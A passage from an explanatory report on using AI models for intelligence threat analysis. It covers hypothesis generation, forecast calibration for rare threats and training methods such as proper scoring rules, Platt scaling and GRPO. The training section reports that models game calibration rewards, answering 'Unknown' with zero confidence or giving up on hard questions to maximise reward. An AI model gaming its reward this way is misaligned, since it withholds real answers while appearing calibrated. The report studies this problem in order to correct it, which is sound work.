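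The two studies differ on why reasoning models do better. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute it to the models testing cases outside their current guess. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, turning on the reasoning mode made the Qwen models more successful, yet they ran fewer tests that contradicted their guesses. Better models may simply form better guesses. The effect of the instructions is stronger evidence that a change in testing helps, because only the instruction changed.

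### Do they ever propose that nothing is going on?

For most people in a security service's files, the true hypothesis is that nothing is going on. If a model never generates that hypothesis, its matrix will lack the most important column.

The best evidence on this comes from science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research puzzles from 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, without the papers' own hypotheses. Only 0.8% of the papers had proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that an expected effect does not exist, and every model proposed one much less often. For 90.6% of the papers that had proposed one, none of the models did. Models that could search the web also rarely proposed one.

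Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data lead models to propose few null hypotheses, because scientists publish positive results far more often than null ones. Training models to please people might also contribute, but versions without this training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. If the training data are the cause, threat analysis could have a similar problem, because books, news reports and case files describe plots in detail and seldom record the thousands of people who looked suspicious but were harmless.

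The analogy has limits. "Keller is doing his job" is a competing explanation with its own evidence, and a model asked for innocent explanations can probably write many of them, but the danger is that nobody will ask. A service could make the harmless explanation a fixed column in every matrix, fill it in first, and list its base rate beside it.

Models also rated hypotheses more leniently than scientists did. Bao and colleagues had thousands of the papers' authors and several AI models rate the machine-written hypotheses. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. A service that uses one model to propose threat hypotheses and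 another to filter them should therefore expect the second to reject too few.

Tests that use intelligence puzzles tend to hide this problem, because every puzzle contains a plot. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, gave models three fictional cases that are popular in training and analytics competitions. The largest, Atlantic Storm, has 111 intelligence reports, of which 65 are relevant. The task is to find the relevant reports and work out what the adversaries intend.

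Yousuf and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4, mostly summarised the reports and missed the hidden connections. They then added a memory that linked each new report to earlier ones in a tree of evidence, which helped the models pick out relevant reports. On the case called Sign of the Crescent, the models' score rose from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Their accounts of the plot remained superficial, and the researchers judged the models inadequate for supporting analysts.

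Current models are far more capable and can read all of these reports at once, so that verdict is weak evidence about them. Repeating the test would not settle much, because the solutions may be in a new model's training data. A more useful test would be to mix such cases with others of the same length in which all the reports are noise, and count how often the model reports a plot in the noise-only cases.

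### Techniques for machines: HypoArena

HypoArena, a benchmark published in July 2026, is the closest test so far of whether structured techniques help a model form hypotheses. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, built its 988 cases from finished documents, including research papers, companies' accounts of computer failures and official accident reports. An AI system rewrote each document to keep the facts but remove the findings, and a second system checked that the answer had not leaked. Human experts examined 60 cases and passed 92% of them.

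The researchers ran 15 models on each case in two ways. In one, the model wrote its hypotheses and supporting evidence in a single pass. In the other, it could choose from 12 techniques adapted from a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, and apply several in sequence. The techniques included ACH, devil's advocacy (building the strongest case against the leading hypothesis) and the premortem (assuming that the hypothesis has proved wrong and working out why).

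Another AI model then compared the sets of hypotheses for each case, two at a time, and chose the better set on qualities such as grounding in the facts, insight and breadth. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges can favour the answer they see first. A statistical model turned these verdicts into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

The techniques raised the score of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points and its share of wins from 12% to 21%. They lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, by nearly 60 points and its share of wins from 72% to 57%. But Zhong and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's original strength and the change in its score, so the techniques do not simply help weak models and hinder strong ones.

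The published ratings show a clearer pattern by subject. The table gives the change in rating when a model used the techniques.

| Subject | Cases | Models that improved, of 15 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | 2 | +6 | −75 |
| Machine learning | 218 | 5 | +66 | −99 |
| Social science | 163 | 4 | +26 | −129 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | 11 | +207 | −18 |
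| Computer failures | 146 | 10 | +32 | −17 |
| Accident investigation | 103 | 12 | +193 | −9 |

Most models got worse on the three scientific subjects and better on the other three. One likely reason is that the scientific cases called for a single hypothesis, while the others allowed any number. Techniques that widen the search are less useful when the answer can include only one idea. Zhong and colleagues also found that some models produced a rich analysis with several plausible hypotheses, then left most of them out of the final answer. Threat analysis is more like accident investigation than laboratory science, so the lower half of the table is more relevant, and its results are more encouraging.

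But the ratings measure how good hypotheses look to judges, not whether they are true. The AI judge did not have the actual cause of the accident to compare them with, and did not investigate it. A set of hypotheses could therefore win for being well grounded, varied and useful even if every one was wrong. Over 1,500 comparisons, human experts ranked the models in almost the same order as the AI judge, though the match was much looser in biomedical science. This shows that the judge's ratings reflect the experts' preferences, but the experts had not checked whether the hypotheses were true either.

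The benchmark also anonymously compared the models' hypotheses with ones drawn from the original documents. The hypotheses from the documents came fourth with one AI judge and seventh with another, so the judges often preferred a model's ideas to those of people who had studied the whole case, including its outcome. The models may sometimes have had better ideas, but they may also have been better at writing the kind of hypothesis that judges reward. The second possibility is more worrying for a security service, whose analysts routinely read persuasive hypotheses.

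The accident reports would allow a stricter test, because most end with a probable cause. Researchers could count how often a model's list of hypotheses included that cause, with and without the techniques. They would have to penalize longer lists, or a model could score well by naming everything that might have gone wrong. The fairest way to do that is to have the model assign a probability to each hypothesis, then score those probabilities against the cause investigators found.

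## How well calibrated are analysts and AI models when they state probabilities?

In the best study of working intelligence analysts, their stated probabilities matched outcomes fairly well and erred towards caution. The strongest AI systems now forecast ordinary political and economic events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Neither finding covers events with a probability under 5%, where most threat hypotheses belong. In a large 2026 test of such events, every AI model overestimated the probability.

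### Scoring five claims

A Brier score requires a probability stated in advance and a later finding of whether the claim was true. Suppose an analyst files these five claims.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army will cross the border this month | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| The group will march on Saturday | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The suspect will leave the country this week | 30% | No | 0.09 |
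| The suspect has a second phone | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The two suspects know each other | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

The gaps add up to 0.8325, so her Brier score is 0.8325 ÷ 5, or about 0.17. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. More than three-quarters of her total comes from the last claim. That does not make 20% a bad estimate, because events with a 20% probability happen one time in five.

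Five claims are far too few to show whether she is calibrated. To measure calibration, someone has to collect many claims, group them by stated probability and compare each group's stated probability with how often its claims proved true. The example below uses invented data for 1,000 claims from one system.

| Stated probability | Claims | Proved true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 14 | 2% |
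| 20% | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A calibration curve plots the first column against the last, and a perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. This system's top group falls well below the diagonal. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two columns weighted by the number of claims in each group, is 4.5 percentage points.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

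Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends on the events, not the forecaster. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the share of claims in each group that are true and the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and that share. For this system, variance minus discrimination plus calibration error is 0.090 − 0.022 + 0.005, or 0.073.

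Like the earlier system that gave every tip 2%, a system that gave all 1,000 claims the base rate of 10% would be calibrated but useless. Its Brier score would be 0.090, worse than that of the system that assigned 70% when it should have assigned 50%.

### The Canadian record

Mandel and Irwin (2021) noted in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. One exception was a division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in the internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports did not include them.

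Mandel and Barnes (*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, 2014) scored 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In one, an analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance of the outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, and their stated probabilities typically differed by about 13 percentage points from how often the events happened.

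Most of that error was underconfidence, meaning that the analysts gave probabilities closer to 50% than they should have. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes attributed to a professional habit of avoiding overstatement. Analysts must defend their judgments to sceptical managers and ministers.

Mandel and Barnes contrasted this with an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts were overconfident and accounted for at most about 20% of the variation. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two groups might not be comparable because they answered different questions. A unit that forecasts mostly predictable things will look good.

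The analysts also used words like "could" and "might" instead of numbers in about 16% of their forecasts. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so the good result did not depend on leaving them out. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated words such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found that the forecasts were well calibrated but underconfident.

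The record has a large gap for threat hypotheses. The forecast events were not rare, since a variance of 0.240 means they happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The analysts also had to choose from nine values, with none between 0 and 10%, so anyone who thought an attack had a 2% chance had to write down either 0 or 10%.

### Correcting and averaging the numbers

If a group of forecasters is always too timid, someone can correct its numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes each forecast f away from 50%:

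corrected forecast = f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

They tried different values of a and found that 2.2 worked best. This value turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%, and it cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 using the same forecasts they then scored, and they warned other organisations not to copy it without studying their own records first.

A security service should be especially careful when adjusting low probabilities. The formula turns 10% into 0.8%, and a simpler version, which rounds to the nine values the unit uses, turns it into zero. That brings forecasts closer to the truth on average, but a 10% chance of an attack is a reason to investigate, and a service given a forecast of zero would close the file.

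Averaging several people's estimates also helps, as it did in the British experiment on competing hypotheses, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose one analyst gives a claim 10% and another gives it 50%. If the claim proves true, their Brier scores average 0.53, while their average estimate of 30% scores 0.49. If it proves false, the figures are 0.13 and 0.09. Either way, averaging improves the score by 0.04, the square of half the difference between the two estimates. The average can still be worse than the better analyst's estimate, but nobody knows in advance which analyst that will be.

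In a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, volunteers were overconfident by about 3 points, and training and teamwork together cut this to 1.

The average of several probability estimates can be much too low when the analysts hold different evidence. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and two analysts with unrelated evidence each arrive at 10%. Each analyst's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, so together the evidence should multiply the odds by 121, which gives a probability of about 55%. If both relied on the same informant, 10% is right. Whoever combines the estimates therefore has to know what evidence each one is based on.

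### What "likely" means to the reader

Analysts usually state probabilities in words, and readers disagree widely about what the words mean. In 1951 US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance of success". The officer who led their review put the odds of success at around 30%, but Kennedy took the words as encouragement.

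Governments have since fixed the meanings. US agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British ones use the Probability Yardstick.

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
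| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges so that no number falls on the border between two words. The American scale has no gaps, and its range for "unlikely" is more than twice as wide as the British one.

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people to read statements containing the US terms and say what numbers they took the terms to mean. Their answers fitted the directive 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Offering the full table through a link or a pop-up box made little difference.

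Even a reader who knows the scale learns little from it about rare threats, because both countries call any probability up to 5% "remote". The fuller search of Keller's records raised the probability that he was planning an attack from 1% to 2.3%, and neither vocabulary can express that change. Yet if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, looking into him is justified at 2.3% but not at 1%.

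### Probability is not confidence

Analysts also report their confidence in a judgment, which describes how good its basis is. Suppose a service gives two men a 5% chance of planning an attack. The first estimate is based on 400 earlier cases with the same pattern, 20 of which were real. The second is based on one anonymous call, and there is a one in eight chance that the caller is a reliable witness. If the caller is reliable, the probability is 40%, and if not, it is 0.1%.

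Both probabilities are 5%, but confidence is high for the first man and low for the second. The difference affects what to do next. Tracing the caller could settle the second case in an afternoon, while one more check on the first man would probably change his probability very little.

Readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood, and may take "we judge with low confidence that he is planning an attack" to mean that an attack is unlikely. The US directive therefore bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. A Brier score evaluates only the stated probability.

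### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems' forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from data series, including one on armed conflict, and others from prediction markets. The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, and they projected parity for November 2026.

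Parity came sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the Brier scores on those questions at 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

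Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the contest in 2024, so each new AI system is compared with their past performance. The organisers accept that their statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time, and they planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

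The forecasting site Metaculus gives ten professional forecasters and the top ten AI bots the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, far too small a gap to count as a human win. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

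Averaging also works for bots, but only when the bots are good. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots did better, at around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A service that averages the answers of many models could therefore do worse than one that uses only the best few.

These are average scores. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), one of the better sources for calibration curves, tested models on 1,367 events and plotted the curves for the best and worst of them. Strong models had an expected calibration error of 5 points or less, and weaker ones had 6 to 20. An error of 5 points or less is good, but the invented system above also averaged 4.5 points while missing by 20 in its top group.

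AI systems do worse on conditional questions, such as whether a suspect's associates will flee if the police arrest him. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on them. Such questions are hard to score, because if the police don't arrest the suspect, no one can observe whether his associates would have fled.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on computer simulations, which researchers can pause and replay 1,000 times to see how often an event follows. The researchers gave 24 models a written report on a paused strategy game, asked for forecasts, then revealed one true fact about what came next. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten. But on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones, because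 the models moved them by the wrong amount.

An analyst may see the same thing after giving a model new evidence. The model's estimate will probably rise when it should, which is reassuring, but it may rise too far, for example from 5% to 40% when 8% was right.

### Forecasting a war

Wars are closer to a security service's work than company filings or election results. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after the training data of the models then available had ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the conflict. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only articles published before each one, and asked 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether Britain would join in.

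The models' probabilities differed from the outcome, counted as 0% or 100%, by an average of 28 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.72 out of 1. They did better on economic consequences (0.79) than on political signals or on whether the war would spread (0.67 each). On the day when nine countries were already involved, the models averaged only 0.55 on questions about further escalation, where answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50.

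The political forecasts were weaker partly because some models gave too much weight to forceful statements. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated British involvement moderately to highly likely, in part because opposition politicians were demanding it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it less likely, and its answer cited the Royal Navy's lack of warships in the Gulf.

The "calibration consistency" score used by Li and colleagues can reward overconfidence, so it does not measure calibration. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% is on average 42 points from the outcome, while one who always says 100% is 30 points away and scores better. The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the first forecaster, who gets 0.21 against the other's 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the results, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. All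 42 questions concern one war, so a model that misjudged the war's general course would get many wrong at once.

Older models did badly at predicting violence across many countries. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could predict if deaths in a conflict would rise at least 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. In 210 cases from countries that the English-language press seldom covers, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama answered yes every time and was right in a quarter of them. In 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o answered no every time and missed all five escalations.

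A simple statistical model given 11 facts about recent violence, and no country names, did better than either. The comparison was unfair at first because the language models had only the country and the dates, but their overall results got worse when Nemkova added three months of event counts to their prompts. They seem to have relied on each country's reputation rather than on what was changing there. Newer models may well not do this, but it would be dangerous in a system that assesses people, because the system could rely on the reputation recorded in a person's file and miss recent changes.

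### Do good scores hold below 5%?

On present evidence, AI models overestimate the probability of rare events. Lee and colleagues ran an old city-building game without a player and asked 24 models to forecast fires, crashes and other disasters. On the 940 questions where the true probability was 5% or less, the true average was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models did as well as a forecaster who answered 5% every time. In a strategy game, the true average was 2%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

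If 1.5% of 1,000 threat hypotheses were real, there would be 15 threats, but a model with these error rates would lead the service to expect between 50 and 300. A service that investigates every hypothesis rated above 2% could investigate nearly all of them, though none would meet that threshold if each were rated at the true average of 1.5%.

Some of the overshoot is unavoidable because the models saw only a written report on each city, while Lee and colleagues chose the questions by replaying the game to find which events were rare. A forecaster who cannot tell a 2% event from a 20% one will sensibly give an estimate in between, which will look too high on a list of rare events. But a forecast based only on the rates from other cities had the same handicap and still beat 8 of the 24 models, and it beat 15 in the strategy game. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and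 the more capable ones overshot by less, so the best current systems would probably do better at higher settings.

The average Brier score barely reflects this kind of error. Stating 5% for events that happen 1.5% of the time adds only 0.0012 to the score, less than a tenth of the gap that once separated superforecasters from the best models. The expected calibration error would be 3.5 percentage points, which is strong calibration by the figures above. Lee and colleagues therefore scored the rare events with a logarithmic measure, which penalises such errors more heavily.

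Models can also put too little probability on extreme outcomes. The models in the strategy game were asked for a figure that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time, but outcomes 150 turns later exceeded it 56% of the time. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, outcomes exceeded the equivalent figure 82% of the time at 20 weeks. A service that asks a model how likely an attack is may get too high a number, and if it asks how large the attack could be, it may get one that is too low. Israel's Southern Command underestimated the possible size of an attack without any AI when its most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers.

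Better models do not automatically fix this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models scored better on epidemic forecasts at a single conventional threshold, but worse on the same forecasts when the score included the most extreme outcomes. They detected growth more reliably but forecast it with too much confidence. The paper recommends scoring forecasts at several high thresholds as well as the usual one. For a security service, that would mean asking for the probability of at least ten, a hundred and a thousand casualties, and checking each set of answers separately.

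## How can a model be trained to state calibrated probabilities for rare threats?

Developers can train a model with a reward that is highest when it reports its actual probability estimate, and they can adjust its stated probabilities afterwards using known outcomes. Both methods work on ordinary questions. In one experiment, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for a model trained with this kind of reward, compared with 37 points for a model rewarded only for right answers. But the models in that experiment were right most of the time. When only one threat in a hundred is real, both methods run into problems, and the records a model learns from are an even bigger problem.

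### Why an honest number scores best

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true and a model states q. Its Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the claim proves true and q² if it does not, so the expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is another, with a loss of −ln(q) if the claim proves true and −ln(1 − q) if it does not.

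Right-or-wrong grading does not train a model to state calibrated probabilities, because the model's stated confidence does not affect its reward. It also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, partly blame such grading for the confident falsehoods that language models produce.

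On yes-or-no questions about rare threats, the same grading pushes a model towards calling every tip harmless. It gives no extra reward for distinguishing a tip with a 5% chance of being a real threat from one with a 0.01% chance.

### What a forecast of zero costs

The Brier score also has a weakness with rare events. For an event with a true probability of 1%, the table shows how much each stated probability adds to the expected loss, compared with stating 1%.

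| Stated probability | Added Brier loss | Added logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If a threat's true probability is 1%, forecasting zero adds almost nothing to the expected penalty under the Brier score, while forecasting 5% adds 16 times as much. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the general rule that a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. A service that investigates every threat above 0.1% would still prefer the 5% forecast, because it would not investigate a threat forecast at zero.

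The honest forecast still has the lowest expected Brier loss, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far when it concludes from similar examples that the score can't be trusted to choose between two forecasts. But a trained model is always somewhat wrong, and when threats are rare, the Brier score barely penalizes the most dangerous kind of error.

The logarithmic loss is infinite if a model states a probability of zero and the threat proves real. Training software cannot work with infinite losses, so developers set a floor on the probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, treated every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limits the loss to about 6.9. With that floor, a model gets the same reward for any probability from zero to 0.1%. In the invented country, where one person in 100,000 is a plotter, nearly every honest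 forecast would fall below the floor.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents proper scores for probabilities as small as one in a billion. It applies them to the chance that a model will produce a particular harmful output, so scores for real-world events would need separate testing.

### Correcting the numbers after training

The easiest remedy is to adjust the model's stated probabilities without changing the model. Developers collect past claims with known outcomes and fit a formula that turns each stated probability into a better calibrated one. Such formulas work on the log-odds of the stated probability q, ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

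- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant.
- Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another, which shifts every forecast up or down.
- Isotonic regression sorts the past claims by stated probability and fits a series of rising steps to the share that proved true.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared these methods on the confidence that small language models stated in their own answers, fitting each formula to half of the answers and testing it on the other half. The figures are average calibration gaps in percentage points.

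| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 56.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 55.5 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 50.7 | 24.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 17.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

Temperature scaling did badly in three of the four cases, although *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it to be the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides the log-odds by a constant, which can move a forecast towards 50% but never past it. If a model states 80% for claims that are true 20% of the time, its scaled forecasts will still be about 30 points too high. Platt scaling can move a forecast past 50%, which a threat model needs if it states 60% for claims that are true 1% of the time.

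None of these methods makes a model better at telling real threats from harmless cases. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Platt scaling left the ranking of answers unchanged in all 22 model-task pairs. Isotonic regression also handles rare events poorly. If only ten of 1,000 past claims were real, it assigns exactly 0% to any claim that scores below all ten.

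A correction fitted to one system may harm another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that forecasts news events, found that Platt scaling, which multiplied log-odds by about 1.73, worked best of the corrections it tried. Mandel and Barnes had applied the same formula to Canadian analysts' forecasts with a constant of 2.2. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the 1.73 constant to a different system, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The constant turns a forecast of 5% into 0.6%. That might suit a model that overstates the probability of rare events, but a security service could confirm this only by checking forecasts against its own outcomes.

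One system can also need different corrections for different material. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one shared correction formula and adds a separate shift for each source of questions, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small where data are scarce. A service could do the same for phone calls, online tips and reports from foreign partners. The paper warns that its calibration results may be optimistic, because forecasts about the same question could appear in both the fitting and test data.

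### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train a model on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases, because a model that sees one threat in every 100 examples has little to learn from. Its probabilities are then right for a world in which half of all cases are threats. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

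If a model trained on equal numbers of threats and non-threats outputs a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. If 1% of real cases are threats, the real odds before correction for the model's output are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%.

| Model states | If 1% of cases are threats | If 0.1% are threats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
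| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, addresses this problem for classifiers in general. Its correction adds a constant to the log-odds, as Platt scaling does, but it needs only the base rates in training and in use, not past outcomes. However, a security service does not know its real base rate well, and as the table shows, a tenfold error in the base rate can turn a 50% probability into 9%.

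The correction also magnifies the model's errors. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out that the correction is exact only if the model was perfect for its training data. If a model gives 90% when it should have given 99%, its error grows from 9 percentage points before the correction to about 42 after it.

Correcting for the base rate can fail completely if the developers made up the extra threats. Discarding harmless cases at random changes the mix but not the cases themselves. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested a different method, which creates artificial rare cases by blending real ones, and found that the correction slightly increased the calibration gap, from 9.0 to 9.6 points. A service short of real plots might ask analysts or a language model to write some. A model trained on these would learn what invented plotters look like, and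 no adjustment to the base rate could fix that.

Nobody knows what share of the cases in a general-purpose language model's training text were threats, so developers have no training base rate to put into the formula. They need known outcomes to correct the model's probabilities.

### Rewarding a model for honest numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and its confidence q in that answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on q, so a right answer earned 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q².

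The extra point for a correct answer is necessary because a model that chooses its own answers could otherwise avoid any loss by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering correctly. With the Brier loss as the only reward, giving that answer with 30% confidence scores −0.21 on average, while "Unknown" scores 0. With the extra point, the average score for the 30% answer rises to p², where p is the chance of being correct, or 0.09 here. The model then does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its actual chance of being correct.

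Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions about short texts, some with a necessary paragraph missing. Its calibration gap was 3 points, compared with 37 for a model trained on right answers alone, and its accuracy was 62%, compared with 63%. On six other sets of questions, its gap was 21 points and the other model's was 46. A model that is 21 points out is still of little use for threats with a probability of 2%.

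Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do game calibration rewards in practice. When they rewarded small models for calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero, and one model gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some rewards that combined accuracy and calibration caused a subtler failure. If the Brier loss counts double, a model maximizes its reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With that reward, accuracy in one test fell by about half on hard questions, from 21% to 10%, but by only about a sixth on easy ones, from 63% to 53%.

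This matters a great deal for a system that writes its own threat hypotheses, because nearly all of them are unlikely to be right. Even under the better reward, a hypothesis with a true probability of 1% earns an average of 0.0001, so the model gains almost nothing by finding a plausible plot instead of writing "Unknown", while "Keller is doing his job", with a probability of 95%, earns 0.90. The reward favours the most probable claim, as designed, but the service also wanted to hear about less likely ones.

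When someone else supplies the claim and the model only states its probability, the model cannot switch to an easier claim, so either the Brier or the logarithmic score can serve as the whole reward. A small model that outputs only a probability may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the right label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same result with less noise.

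### A hidden source of overconfidence

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then divides that score by the spread of rewards in the group, a small detail that can undo a good reward.

Suppose a threat has a probability of 2%, and the model states 1% on one try and 2% on another. Under the logarithmic score, the 1% answer scores about 0.01 higher each time the threat proves false, and the 2% answer scores about 0.69 higher each time it proves real. Over 100 such cases, 98 false and 2 real, these differences add up to about 1.0 for the 1% answer and 1.4 for the 2% answer, so training correctly favours 2%. But if training divides the two scores in each case by their spread, every difference becomes the same size. The 1% answer then wins 98 times and loses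 twice, so training pushes the model towards the lower number.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, both in a simulation and in a model that predicted the results of gene experiments. The calibration gaps were 24 and 29 points with the division and at most 4 points without it. In the simulation, the model ended up stating only the lowest or highest number available. It sorted cases above and below 50% equally accurately with or without the division, so a test of right and wrong answers would not have revealed the fault. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *AlphaBet* that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

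### Training on questions that events have settled

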